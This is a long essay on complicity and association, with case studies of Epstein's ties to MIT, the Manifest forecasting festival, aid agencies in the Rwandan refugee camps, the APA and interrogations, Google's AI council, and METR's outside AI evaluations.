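One commenter objected that hard rules are useful because they bind people with different beliefs, including those convinced that the rule is wrong in their case. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it is short, and that a community can't organise itself around a version full of clauses about intention. The post's author replied that the short version already contains a clause about intention. People who drive accept some risk of killing a pedestrian, but hardly anyone thinks they break the commandment by driving. Similarly, a guest breaks a house rule by smashing a glass on purpose, but not by accidentally dropping it.

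The two sides may be talking about different beliefs. A rule against poisoning people can bind a man who thinks that poisoning his neighbour would be for the best, and still not apply to a man who thinks the bottle contains sugar. The first is wrong about whether to follow the rule, while the second doesn't know he is doing what it forbids. The commenter's point holds for the first man and the author's for the second. An applicant who knows that her laboratory makes poison gas, and expects to do less harm than her rival, resembles the first man, so the belief condition doesn't exempt her.

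The post's rule does excuse people who avoid finding out what their work is for. Suppose two chemists work at a company that claims to make pesticides but actually makes nerve gas. The first asks what the compounds are for, and her managers show her convincing forged trials on wheat. The second sees soldiers collecting the drums, guesses that a question might cost her the job, and never asks. Neither believes that she is making weapons, so neither breaks the rule as the post states it. Lepora and Goodin's test treats them differently because it also counts what a person should have known. Without some such addition, the rule gives people a reason not to ask, and a company could protect its staff from guilt by telling them as little as possible.

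A guest who breaks a glass while juggling doesn't mean to break it, but few hosts would call it an accident. The bar could likewise be revised to cover people who would have seen the danger if they had taken reasonable trouble to look. This preserves most of the post's aim, because being right about the danger still isn't enough for an accuser to show that someone did wrong. It leaves open how much a person must investigate before she can say that she didn't know, a question Williams noticed but set aside. The chemist only had to ask about the drums, but a newcomer to an AI company can read for months and find that experts disagree about whether the technology is likely to be disastrous. If she stopped reading when the job offer came, she is more like the chemist who looked away from the soldiers. If she considered the warnings seriously and honestly rejected them, she may be mistaken, but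 she didn't avoid finding out.

The unrepaired condition is also strictest for the people who have thought most about the danger. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic while giving a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future, comes much closer to violating the bar than a colleague who has never thought about the risk. Under the repaired condition, the colleague is open to criticism too. A "fairly high chance" also can't mean the same probability for every harm. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 5% believes it probably won't happen, yet few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, and the risk from AI also falls on everyone who never agreed to take it.

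## Does attending or hosting an event make one party to what the guests do?

Many people accused of collaboration went to the supposed wrongdoer's dinner, spoke at the same conference, or sent out the invitations, but never took a job with him. Lepora and Goodin class this as consorting, which falls short of complicity as long as it contributes nothing to the wrong. But a guest's presence can contribute by making the host look respectable or putting him in touch with someone he can use. It may also suggest to onlookers that the guest approves of him, keep other people away, or give the guest a chance to change his mind.

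### Being friends with a bad person

Friendship is a closer tie than attendance, so if being friends with a bad person doesn't by itself make someone a party to what he does, attending one dinner at his house can hardly do so. In *On having bad persons as friends* (2018), the philosopher Jessica Isserow asks what is wrong with such a friendship. In her example, designed to rule out easy answers, a decent woman has a friend who treats her well, and she rarely sees how he treats others. But she knows that he is, for instance, a committed racist, and that his racism affects whom he would hire and which policies he supports. Most people feel that she has gone wrong somewhere.

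Isserow argues against the explanation that she is giving him kindness he doesn't deserve, because friends forgive and comfort one another without checking who deserves it, and somebody who cheered you up purely out of duty would be a poor friend. The friendship might also be risky, since he could turn on her or damage her reputation. Taking that risk would make her imprudent, like a diabetic who befriends the owner of a sweet shop, but it wouldn't explain why the friendship still seems wrong if she keeps it secret.

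The suggestion closest to an accusation of collaboration is that a wrongdoer's friend abets him. On this view, her company makes his life pleasant and shows him that he can behave as he does and still be welcome, so he has less reason to change. Isserow objects that if friendship alone made people responsible for what their friends do, anyone could earn credit for famine relief by befriending aid workers. Isserow accepts that a friend who actively encouraged his projects might share responsibility for them, and notes that people accepting awards thank their families for love and support, not only for help with the work. So the abetting view may be right about a friend whose support helps him continue, but anyone who accuses her has to show that it does.

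Isserow argues that the woman has her moral priorities wrong. By choosing him as a friend, she treats a grave vice as a small one that his kindness to her can outweigh, and she may signal indifference to his victims. Isserow calls this moral complacency. It is a fault even if the friendship doesn't change what he does, but it doesn't make her a bad person.

This fault is harder to find in someone who merely attends an event. Isserow thinks that choosing a friend involves judging him favourably, whereas nobody who buys a conference ticket has judged all the other ticket-holders. The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that there is a clear limit even to which beliefs are acceptable in a friend. *Friendship and Blackballing for Bad Beliefs* examines proposed tests for beliefs bad enough to disqualify a friend, such as that they are extreme, irrational or dehumanising, and argues that every test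 fails. There may still be a limit, just as some men are bald although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. But the failure of these tests would be a good reason to be wary of a host who claims to have a precise rule.

Isserow makes an exception for someone who befriends a bad person only to influence him, because she thinks the friendship is a pretence. In practice, motives are often mixed. Seth Lloyd, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stayed friends with the financier Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's 2008 conviction for sex offences. Lloyd later told investigators that he had hoped to help rehabilitate Epstein. He also valued Epstein as a source of research money.

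### What Epstein got from MIT

Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. According to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, the university received ten gifts from him between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his conviction. Of that $750,000, $225,000 went to Lloyd's work and $525,000 to the MIT Media Lab, a research centre that Joi Ito then directed. Epstein also visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017.

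MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. The firm's *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) suggests that Epstein may have given money after his conviction partly to launder his reputation. Other universities had turned him down. In 2012 he sent two gifts of $50,000 to support Lloyd, to see "if the line jingles", as he wrote in an email. Lloyd gave MIT's staff only the name of the assistant handling the payment, and the investigators concluded that he did so to prevent any vetting.

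Ito met Epstein in 2013 at a TED conference. Several witnesses said that the organisers had barred Epstein, so he met people in the hallways and a hotel lobby. One of Ito's staff sent him Epstein's Wikipedia page, which reported that at least 40 girls had come forward with similar stories. Ito then asked influential people about Epstein, and he told the investigators that they had vouched for Epstein. Meeting a former prime minister of Israel and other prominent people at Epstein's gatherings also influenced Ito. Even if those guests never spoke in Epstein's favour, Ito took their presence as a kind of character reference. The acquaintance who had introduced the two men advised Ito to mention Epstein's gifts to Harvard if MIT objected.

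The introductions were useful to both sides. Epstein introduced Ito to a researcher whom the lab hired largely because Epstein subsidised the cost, and Ito hoped that Epstein would lead him to other rich donors. Epstein also claimed to have arranged gifts to the lab of $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black, but according to MIT News, the investigators found no evidence that he had. *How convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein embedded himself in the scientific world* (Abraham, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on newly released government files, which show that Epstein kept in close contact with nearly 30 prominent scientists, some of whom consulted him about publications, visas or public relations.

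Some people at MIT saw the danger in lending Epstein respectability. Three vice-presidents who knew of his conviction approved his gifts to the Media Lab from 2013, but only if the gifts stayed fairly small and he did not publicise them. He repeatedly publicised them anyway. His visits, which the vice-presidents didn't know about, also gave him the respectability that the ban on publicity was meant to deny him. Secrecy also did harm because, as the Executive Committee of MIT's governing body complained, recording the gifts as anonymous meant that only a few people could see how much he had given, so most of those who might have objected never had the chance.

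In March 2016 the lab held a memorial event for the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a friend of Epstein's. Ito let Epstein sit in his private office during the event but not attend it. Afterwards a staff member told colleagues they could post photographs as long as Epstein was not in any of them. These precautions suggest that Ito and the staff member did not consider Epstein's company harmless.

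Nothing Ito or Lloyd did after Epstein's conviction could have contributed to the crimes for which he had already gone to jail. At worst, they condoned those crimes. But if Epstein was still abusing girls, the company of famous scientists could have helped him, because it might have made police and parents less likely to believe an accusation against him. New York had registered him at the level that indicates a high risk of reoffending, so anyone who knew his record had reason to consider this possibility. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, that could be enough for complicity, even if nobody can trace a particular crime to the hosts' help.

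The hosts also wronged their own staff, and would have done so even if Epstein had never committed another crime. Braceras and colleagues report that staff at the lab called him "Voldemort", and that one woman felt disgusted when he arrived with female assistants in their twenties. The lab's director of development once greeted him so that Ito's assistant, who was uncomfortable with him, wouldn't have to. The Executive Committee called it "completely unacceptable" that Epstein could come to campus without anyone alerting the campus police.

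The guests at these meetings were less to blame than Ito. In a statement on the MIT Media Lab site, one researcher describes presenting work to Epstein at Ito's request. The researcher took no money from Epstein and felt uncomfortable but didn't act on it, and deeply regrets going. Ito had chosen Epstein as a visitor and vouched for him, and it is hard for researchers to refuse a meeting that their director has arranged.

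### The quarrel over Manifest

Epstein was a convicted criminal, whereas the objections to Manifest, a festival about forecasting, were mostly to what some of the guests believed. Manifest took place in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. Its main subject was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. About a week later, the Guardian published a report on it by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. According to Quillette (2024), the report alleged that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given dishonestly obtained money to Lightcone Infrastructure, and that this non-profit had used it to buy Lighthaven and host conferences that gave a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

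Lightcone denied buying the venue with FTX money. Quillette's writer thought the Guardian's report was shabby and described the event as a gathering of people interested in ideas. *Against the Guardian’s hit piece on Manifest* complains that the report made bizarre factual errors, one of which the newspaper corrected, and tried to discredit a whole group by collecting things that sounded bad from a few of its members.

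Mistakes about who paid for the building don't settle whether the guests were well chosen. One anonymous attendee thought the article flawed but agreed with its main complaint. At Manifest and another event held at Lighthaven around the same time, this attendee counted eight special guests associated with eugenics or with theories of racial differences in intelligence. Some people at the festival would mention an interest in "demographics" to find out whether a stranger was open to racist ideas. The attendee also found people extremely friendly and would probably go again.

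Austin Chen, one of the organisers, answered the critics in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and asked people to blame him, not his co-organisers, the venue or the other attendees. He had looked for notable people with something interesting to share, who would enjoy the festival and whom many attendees would enjoy hearing.

Chen went through the disputed guests one by one. Richard Hanania, a political writer who says he has left his earlier extremism behind but is still deliberately provocative about race, had publicly defended prediction markets and helped run a forecasting competition. Jonathan Anomaly had given an impressive talk about screening embryos for genetic traits. Chen invited Brian Chau, who opposes slowing AI down, to debate Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. Chen did not endorse everything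 his guests believed, and he found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful, but he thought having something to add mattered more than having a spotless past. He also argued that a prediction market can't work without people who disagree enough to bet against each other.

Chen had a short list of people he would not admit because of past misconduct in related communities, but he was not prepared to turn people away for unpopular opinions. He also hired security guards and appointed two people attendees could go to with problems.

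On the feedback form, attendees gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 for whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. People who had stayed away did not fill in the form, but some replied under Chen's post. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank would normally have been very keen on such an event, but he wrote that he didn't attend because of guests with "edgy" opinions. He wanted to talk about forecasting and did not want to balance out someone who had made dehumanising remarks about black people.

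One black attendee had nearly stayed home because of Hanania. At the festival, the attendee walked past someone asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly", and did not feel great about hearing it. But many of the provocative guests were kind, and one listened to the attendee's objections to his online posts. The attendee had a good time but thought it reasonable for other black people to conclude that a conference with such guests might be racist.

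Another commenter defended Hanania's place there. Hanania had publicly praised this commenter's defence of surrogacy, then invited the commenter onto his podcast to discuss being gay and the future of the Republican Party, subjects likely to challenge his right-leaning listeners.

### Balancing the guest list

A couple of months before the festival, Chen and his co-organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. He was worried about what he calls evaporative cooling, in which a high proportion of provocative guests puts reasonable people off coming, which raises the proportion further.

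Suppose that 100 people plan to attend an event and 10 of them are provocateurs. Fifteen of the others drop out because they won't attend anything where provocateurs make up 10% or more of the guests. The provocateurs are now 10 of 85, or about 12%, which is too many for another 15 people, who also drop out. That leaves 10 provocateurs among 70 guests, or about 14%, and another 20 people drop out. Provocateurs now make up 20% of the remaining 50 guests, though the host didn't invite any more of them.

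Chen's remedy was to invite people who were "warm, kind and gracious", including Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who later joined Anthropic. In the example, adding twenty such guests would reduce the starting proportion to 10 in 120, or about 8%, and nobody would drop out. But critics answered that many people care about the number of racists at an event, not the proportion. Adding guests would not satisfy someone who refuses to attend a conference with even one racist.

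The pleasant philosophers may even make matters worse. One critic pointed out that anyone who wanted to make fringe views look respectable would draw up such a list, with a few people to hint at the views and many harmless intellectuals to talk about something else, though the critic did not think Chen had meant to do this. A better counterweight to a provocateur is an opponent who will dispute his provocative claims, as Elmore argued with Chau about AI. A guest who gives a talk on Aristotle leaves those claims unanswered, and her good reputation may help him anyway. If she knows that this is partly why the host wants her, she has a good reason to ask who else is coming.

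### How much attendance reveals

One critic's peers would take attendance at the same conference as Hanania as a sign that the critic didn't think Hanania was too bad. Chen asked whether society would be better off if people treated attendance as support for everyone else present. Another critic replied that "support" was too strong a word, but that eating with people has long conveyed at least toleration, and a few individuals can't abolish that custom by disagreeing with it. Chen was more hopeful, because a guest could tell her friends that she disapproved of some speakers and had come to hear others.

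How much the friends should infer depends on what else the event offers. Suppose that 10% of forecasters share a speaker's offensive views, and that 60% of them would attend a festival where he appears, compared with 30% of those who disagree, since most people come for the forecasting. Then 6% of all forecasters attend and agree with him, while 27% attend and disagree. A friend who hears that a forecaster went should raise the probability that the forecaster agrees with the speaker from 10% to 6/33, or about 18%. If the event were a rally for the speaker's views, only 1% of those who disagree might go, and the probability would be about 87%.

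So attending a festival on another subject is weak evidence of approval, while attending a rally is strong evidence. Manifest falls somewhere between a rally and a technical conference. Its organisers also wanted to build friendships and a community, and people who help build a community have more reason to care who belongs to it.

Even when onlookers infer approval, the guest has not necessarily contributed to a wrong. If an onlooker wrongly decides that she is a racist, she is the one who suffers for it. But an onlooker might decide that the speaker must be respectable because she was there, and then publish his work or give him a job in which he can act on his prejudices. Her presence would then have helped him. Catholic writers would call it scandal if her example led others into wrongdoing. The risk is greater for a well-known guest than for a student at the back, and greater still if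 she shares a stage with him and says nothing about his views.

One critic of Manifest wanted people to stigmatise mixed events so that organisers would separate the objectionable guests from everyone else. That could protect the people such guests drive away. It would also prevent conversations like the one in which the black attendee found a provocateur willing to listen.

Hoping to change minds is a respectable reason for going, but it is easy to claim and hard to check. The black attendee raised an objection with the man directly and had nothing to lose by it. Lloyd received research money from the man he hoped to rehabilitate, which gave him a reason not to press too hard. A guest who says she attends to persuade someone should be able to remember what she said to that person, and ideally a time when she lost something by saying it.

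### No-platforming and the free-inquiry reply

To no-platform someone is to refuse them a venue, or withdraw an invitation, because of their views. In "No Platforming" (2018), the philosophers Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan defend the practice at universities, on grounds that they think liberals should accept. Unlike a public square, a university is not open to any speaker. Its academics constantly judge the quality of work when they decide whom to hire, what to publish and what to teach, and nobody calls it censorship when a geography department turns down an applicant who believes the earth is flat. Refusing to host a speaker who falls below the standards of the relevant discipline extends the same practice. Simpson and Srinivasan acknowledge that this approach is harder to apply where experts disagree about the standards. They discuss the feminist Germaine Greer, whose views on trans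 women led to a petition against her lecture at Cardiff University in 2015.

Their argument supports Manifest's critics less than it might seem to. Manifest is a festival, not a university department, and Hanania's qualification for attending was his work on prediction markets, not his opinions about race. The argument supports excluding lab staff from an AI conference even less, since few people know more about how the models work.

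Neil Levy, another philosopher, argues that an invitation is itself evidence that the speaker is credible, because it shows that competent people think he is worth hearing. This applies to any host whose judgement people trust. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust someone's judgement or reasoning rather than about the subject itself. It remains even if an opponent refutes the speaker's arguments, since the audience may decide that he lost the debate and still think that a serious institution considered him worth debating. Ito reasoned in much the same way when he took Epstein's association with eminent people as a sign that Epstein was acceptable company.

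The effect is largest when the guest has less standing than the host. Epstein badly needed MIT's prestige after 2008, whereas the chief executive of a large AI company gains very little prestige from a panel organised by campaigners. He might still benefit if the public begins to think that people who worry about safety trust him.

Defenders of free inquiry reply that hosts make mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a suppressed opinion may turn out to be true, and that people who never hear a false one defended stop understanding why it is false. Some who sided with Chen added that excluding one person for his opinions discourages everyone with unusual opinions, and that the list of forbidden topics tends to grow. Exclusion can also be evidence in the speaker's favour. One commenter said that hearing that a book had been banned was enough to make them download it,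 to find out what others didn't want them to know.

That last point is a better argument against cancelling invitations than against never sending them. Every host leaves out nearly everyone, and people don't seek out writers because Manifest never considered them. Mill's argument also supports a right to hear Hanania more than it supports listing him as a special guest, since anyone curious can read him online. It is strongest when a disputed opinion bears on the subject of the event. For example, a conference on AI policy that refused to hear anyone who opposed a pause would leave its audience worse informed about AI policy.

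### Why a host has more to answer for

A guest has little control over who else attends, and she may not see the full list until after she has bought her ticket. The host decides whom to include and how to treat them. He can sell someone a ticket, advertise them as a special guest, pay them a fee or give them a prize. Each shows the public more about his opinion of them than the last, and gives them more that they can use elsewhere. One critic suggested that Manifest could have left Hanania off the list of special guests on its website and still let him attend. People could then have argued with him there without the event honouring him.

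In February 2019, staff at the Media Lab began returning a $25,000 donation from Epstein without asking Ito first. One of them explained to him that the lab had just given its Disobedience Award to founders of the #MeToo movement, and that keeping Epstein's money would be a slap in the face to the winners.

A host who says that everybody is welcome is still choosing who comes, because some people will stay away if certain others attend. Chen gained Hanania and lost the forecaster. He may have been right to think the exchange worthwhile, but absent people are easy to overlook because the host meets only those who came. He doesn't have to give each of them a veto over the guest list, but he ought to ask some of them why they stayed away before he concludes that it did no harm.

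The owner of the venue is further removed from what the guests do. Lightcone rented Lighthaven to the organisers and gave them a lot of freedom over whom to invite. It contributed to the event, as any landlord does, but it didn't choose Hanania, and Chen was right to direct complaints about particular guests to himself. A landlord would be more responsible if it knew that a customer was inviting someone likely to assault people on the premises.

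### Lab staff and their critics at the same party

Lighthaven also hosts The Curve, a conference that began in November 2024 and brings staff from frontier AI labs together with their critics, policy specialists and journalists. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke there about both his optimism about AI and his fear of it. A critic who attends may learn things that the labs do not publish, and the labs' staff hear objections in person. The labs may also benefit, because they can tell legislators that they listen to their critics. Her attendance would contribute to a wrong if it helped the labs avoid safeguards they ought to have adopted. She can reduce the risk by repeating in public what she told them in private, so that nobody mistakes her attendance for agreement.

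In 2025 Elmore, who had debated Chau at Manifest, wrote a farewell message to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers. She said she would not be friends with anybody who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to such people and where they could feel part of safety work while, as she saw it, betraying humanity. They could still contact her to pass on damaging information or to get help with leaving. She also admitted that she had been hypocritical in telling people they were deluded to think they could influence AI companies from the inside while she was trying to influence effective altruism from the inside.

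Some of the objections came from her own supporters. One man who had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier writing, didn't think it was a good idea to write off people like him. Another donor agreed that some effective altruists were making disaster more likely by working on AI, but thought it unfair to blame all of them. Somebody cited a survey of the movement's online forum in which only 5% of users wanted to speed AI up, while 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence and 26% wanted a pause now. A defender answered that this missed her point, because she was accusing people who believe the labs have a double-digit chance of killing everyone and who stay friendly with them anyway, or take their salaries. One reader tentatively disagreed with her overall, but thought fear of social consequences was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose working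 at the labs.

Isserow's argument only partly supports Elmore. The bad person in Isserow's puzzle has serious vices and identifies with his reprehensible attitudes. A lab employee who sincerely believes she is making AI safer has no such attitudes, even if she is badly mistaken and her work is dangerous. Someone who befriends her isn't necessarily treating cruelty or contempt as a minor fault. Isserow's charge of complacency fits better if the friend agrees with Elmore about the danger but keeps quiet about it to avoid spoiling the evening.

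Elmore's more practical claim is that a warm welcome helps lab staff feel they belong to the safety effort, which presumably makes it easier for them to stay in their jobs. This is the abetting view again, and it could well be true of some people. Someone already having doubts may leave sooner if her friends stop reassuring her. But she may also conclude that her critics are hostile and spend all her time with colleagues who share her employer's outlook, in which case the critics lose whatever influence they had. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about which happens more often. Elmore's offer to help people leave reduces the second risk, though an employee just beginning to have doubts may find it hard to call someone who has publicly accused her of betraying humanity.

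A person can refuse to socialise with people and still meet them. Elmore's stated objections would allow her to debate a lab's chief executive in public, where nobody has to be nice, but not to join the drinks afterwards. For someone who thinks as she does, this is a reasonable line to draw for herself, since she can say what she thinks of the company on stage but would have to keep quiet about it at the party to be polite. It is harder to justify as a rule for everybody, because some critics do speak up at parties.

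The researcher who thinks a frontier AI lab endangers the public could therefore accept its invitation without becoming party to what it does. On the panel, she can tell the audience that she thinks the lab is reckless. Eating the lab's food at the party and disagreeing with its engineers contributes nothing to its work. If the recruitment team asks to put her photograph on the careers page, she should say no, because her attendance would then help the lab recruit.

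## When does advising, evaluating or taking money become collaboration?

A researcher who won't work for a lab may still be asked for her opinion of its safety plan. Advisers, evaluators and people who take grants help an organisation without joining it, and usually nobody there gives them orders, but they may still be collaborating. Suppose a nightclub owner who keeps his fire exits locked hires an inspector. If she can fail the club and tell the fire service, her visit is a threat to him. If he chooses which rooms she sees and owns her report, he may get a safety certificate to display. His customers are then worse off than if she had never come, because they think the building is safe.

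To judge whether an adviser is collaborating, it helps to ask whose plan the advice serves, whether she can refuse a task and publish what she finds, who pays her, and whether the client mainly wants her name. The answers can conflict, since an adviser may help a client look respectable without being paid, or may take the client's money and still make trouble for the client.

### Feeding the camps in Zaire

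In 1994 more than two million people fled Rwanda, most of them Hutu, and many settled in camps in Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi. Among them were the soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide of the Tutsi, which killed between 500,000 and a million people in a hundred days. These men soon controlled the camps. They diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents and used the other refugees as human shields. In *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps*, Goodin and Lepora ask how far the aid agencies were complicit in that abuse.

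The agencies had handed over some of this power themselves. *On complicity and compromise* recounts that the UN refugee agency wanted lists of people entitled to food, and militia leaders compiled them. When security worsened, the agency hired 300 guards with powers of arrest and let the camp leaders choose them. If a leader lists 120 people for every 100 in his camp, a sixth of the food is surplus that he can sell or give to his fighters. An agency that counted people itself could feed the same families without giving him that surplus.

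One nurse said of her work, "I close my eyes and I treat people". Lepora and Goodin think connivance may describe her attitude but not the conduct of the agencies, which knew that their supplies strengthened the militias. The agencies were not collaborators in the book's strict sense, because they never adopted the militias' plan, but their knowing contribution made them complicit. Lepora and Goodin still think that medical and logistical help was right at the height of the cholera epidemic that struck the Goma camps in July 1994 and killed tens of thousands. Every option, including leaving, was wrong in some way, so Lepora and Goodin would choose by the consequences.

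They also distinguish between the agencies' contributions. Letting armed men settle among the civilians was essential to the abuse, because the militias could not otherwise have used the civilians as cover. The food and water given during the epidemic were only potentially essential, because the militias might have diverted them and been unable to manage without them. By that test, the officials who set up the camps are much more to blame than the nurse.

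Once the epidemic had passed, the agencies disagreed about whether to stay. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) decided in November 1994 to leave because it judged that its aid was now strengthening the people responsible for the genocide. The International Rescue Committee also withdrew from Goma. MSF's Belgian and Dutch sections hoped to improve conditions from inside, and the refugees still needed care, so both sections stayed into 1995 before leaving too.

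The agencies disagreed partly about facts. The Security Distillery's *Doctors with dilemmas* quotes an aid worker who recalls trying to get supplies directly to women and children while some partner agencies didn't believe that anyone was diverting aid. Yet militiamen were killing refugees they suspected of being Tutsi, sometimes in front of MSF staff. An agency that doubted the diversion could at least have checked by counting its supplies.

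The camps lasted until late 1996, so the departures did not end the militias' control. Most agencies stayed and the supplies kept coming, so this doesn't show that leaving was pointless. It suggests that the French section's strongest reason for leaving was to stop contributing to the abuse, not any hope of ending it. The sections that stayed had a good reason to do so as long as their patients would have died without them, but a weaker one when another agency could have taken over the clinic.

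### The doctor in the prison

A doctor who treats a torture victim has less freedom to act than an aid agency, which is partly why Henry Shue, unlike Lepora and Goodin, thinks she should refuse. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Tokyo (1975) forbids doctors to take part in torture, supply knowledge for it, or be present when anyone uses or threatens it. It also requires that doctors have complete clinical independence in deciding how to care for their patients.

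The doctor can test her independence by finding out whether the guards will leave the prisoner in the infirmary when she says he is unfit to go back, and whether she can record the true cause of his injuries and send the record to somebody outside. If she can do both, she may shorten his ordeal and preserve evidence against the people who caused it, but if she can do neither, her treatment prepares him for the next session. How often she visits matters too, since *On complicity and compromise* also grades a contribution by its frequency. A doctor who visits every week contributes more than one who treats one bleeding man in an emergency, and the interrogators can plan around a regular schedule.

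### The psychologists and the Pentagon

Interrogators can also want an expert for reasons unrelated to the prisoner's health. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that harm to a prisoner's mind was not torture if the interrogator hadn't intended severe mental pain, and that he could show he lacked this intent by consulting experts. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) describes this advice as background to its investigation of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for American psychologists. Under the Justice Department's advice, a psychologist's involvement had legal value almost regardless of what she said.

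In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force on the ethics of national security work. It wrote twelve guidelines, which the APA's board adopted as an emergency measure within a week. Hoffman and colleagues, lawyers hired by the APA, later reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that the APA's ethics director and some other officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department's own rules. The officials mainly wanted to win the department's favour, but they also wanted good publicity and no limits on psychologists' growing role in national security work.

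According to the investigators, for three years afterwards the ethics director secretly worked with defence officials to defeat proposals that would have barred psychologists from interrogations at Guantanamo Bay. He regularly cleared the APA's position and public statements in advance with a senior army psychologist. As a Defense Department contractor, he also helped train psychologists for interrogation work. The investigators found many emails about how to please the department and handle the press, but little discussion of what the right ethical position was.

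The investigators found no proof that APA officials knew of a programme of "enhanced" interrogation. But by June 2005 the Red Cross and the press had reported detailed allegations of abuse, and the investigators concluded that the officials deliberately avoided learning more. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, deliberate ignorance of that kind is not an excuse.

Defenders of the psychologists' role argued that a psychologist could act as a safety monitor and stop an interrogation that went too far. Some may have done so. But a military psychologist whose commander wants her to carry on needs grounds for refusing, and a clear professional rule is about the best she could have, because she can say she would lose her licence for breaking it. By keeping the rules vague, the APA weakened this argument for having psychologists there. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman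 Report* accuses the APA of helping to shield the torture programme from ethical challenge.

The APA apologised. According to VOA, Nadine Kaslow, who led the committee that commissioned the review, said, "We profoundly regret and apologize for the behavior and the consequences that ensued". The findings remain in dispute. The APA's own division of military psychologists set up a task force to respond, and several people criticised in the review sued for defamation.

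Two members of the 2005 task force later broke with it. Michael Wessells resigned in January 2006. Jean Maria Arrigo spoke publicly about the task force in 2007 and set up an archive of its papers at the University of Colorado, which the investigators used. An adviser who finds that she has lent her name to someone else's plan can often tell people how her advice came about, even when she can't withdraw it.

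### Eight advisers and one objection

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that Google employees had published an open letter demanding her removal, citing, among other things, her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination on grounds of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn, saying only that he didn't believe this was the right forum. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met.

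The staff wrote that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", in a passage of their letter that Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) reproduces. In a longer extract, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they made a separate argument that the harms of AI follow old patterns of discrimination, so her views run directly against the work the council was meant to do.

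James replied in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019) that the charge of bigotry was odd, since she is a black woman who at 12 helped integrate a white school in Richmond, where other children stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She had wanted to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her. She also mentioned that her foundation relies on Google's products and worries that Google suppresses conservative opinions, so the seat was also useful to her side.

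The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had meant to serve on Google's AI ethics council. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* quotes her as saying during the row that she knew "worse about one of the other people". Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, explains that Google wanted forceful critics who knew things its own staff didn't and who could still listen to one another. At their first meeting, they were to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. She thought everybody would be less safe without the council, especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it.

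Bryson would have worked alongside James rather than for her. Arguing with James about face recognition seems unlikely to have helped James defeat the Equality Act. Nor would Bryson have had to endorse James's opinions. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, says that members would speak only for themselves. Google gave James any standing she gained from the seat, so complaints about endorsement should be directed at Google, much as complaints about a festival's special guests should be directed at the person who invited them.

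The argument about the council's purpose is better. Someone who opposes legal protection for a group may be a poor judge of software that could harm its members. That is a reason for Google to choose someone other than James, or to add a member who would contradict her, but it doesn't make the other seven members responsible for her views. A member who thought she would ruin the council's advice could reasonably have resigned because the work was no longer worth doing.

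Several experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* had an objection that applied to all eight members of Google's council. The council could not stop a project, and it would have met only four times in the year. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University thought such boards give insight at best and cover at worst. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but a company can summarise a quarrel as a "range of perspectives". If these critics are right, eight people with admirable opinions would have been at least as useful to a company looking for cover, and probably more useful.

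Bryson answers that nobody ever meant the council to control Google. This is a fair answer if the public understood that. An adviser can help by saying publicly what she may and may not do, and by finding out who the other advisers are before she accepts. Bryson admits that she was busy and put off looking them up.

### What outside evaluators agree to

An adviser on face recognition can do useful work in an afternoon with a draft policy, but someone who wants to know whether a company's unreleased AI system is dangerous needs access to the system, which only the company can provide. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, has negotiated such access since 2023.

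METR did its early evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under a confidentiality agreement that gave it no right to disclose its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its later statement that nobody should think it had audited either model. The correction mattered because a safety group's name on a launch document can reassure people about a product that the group had no power to criticise.

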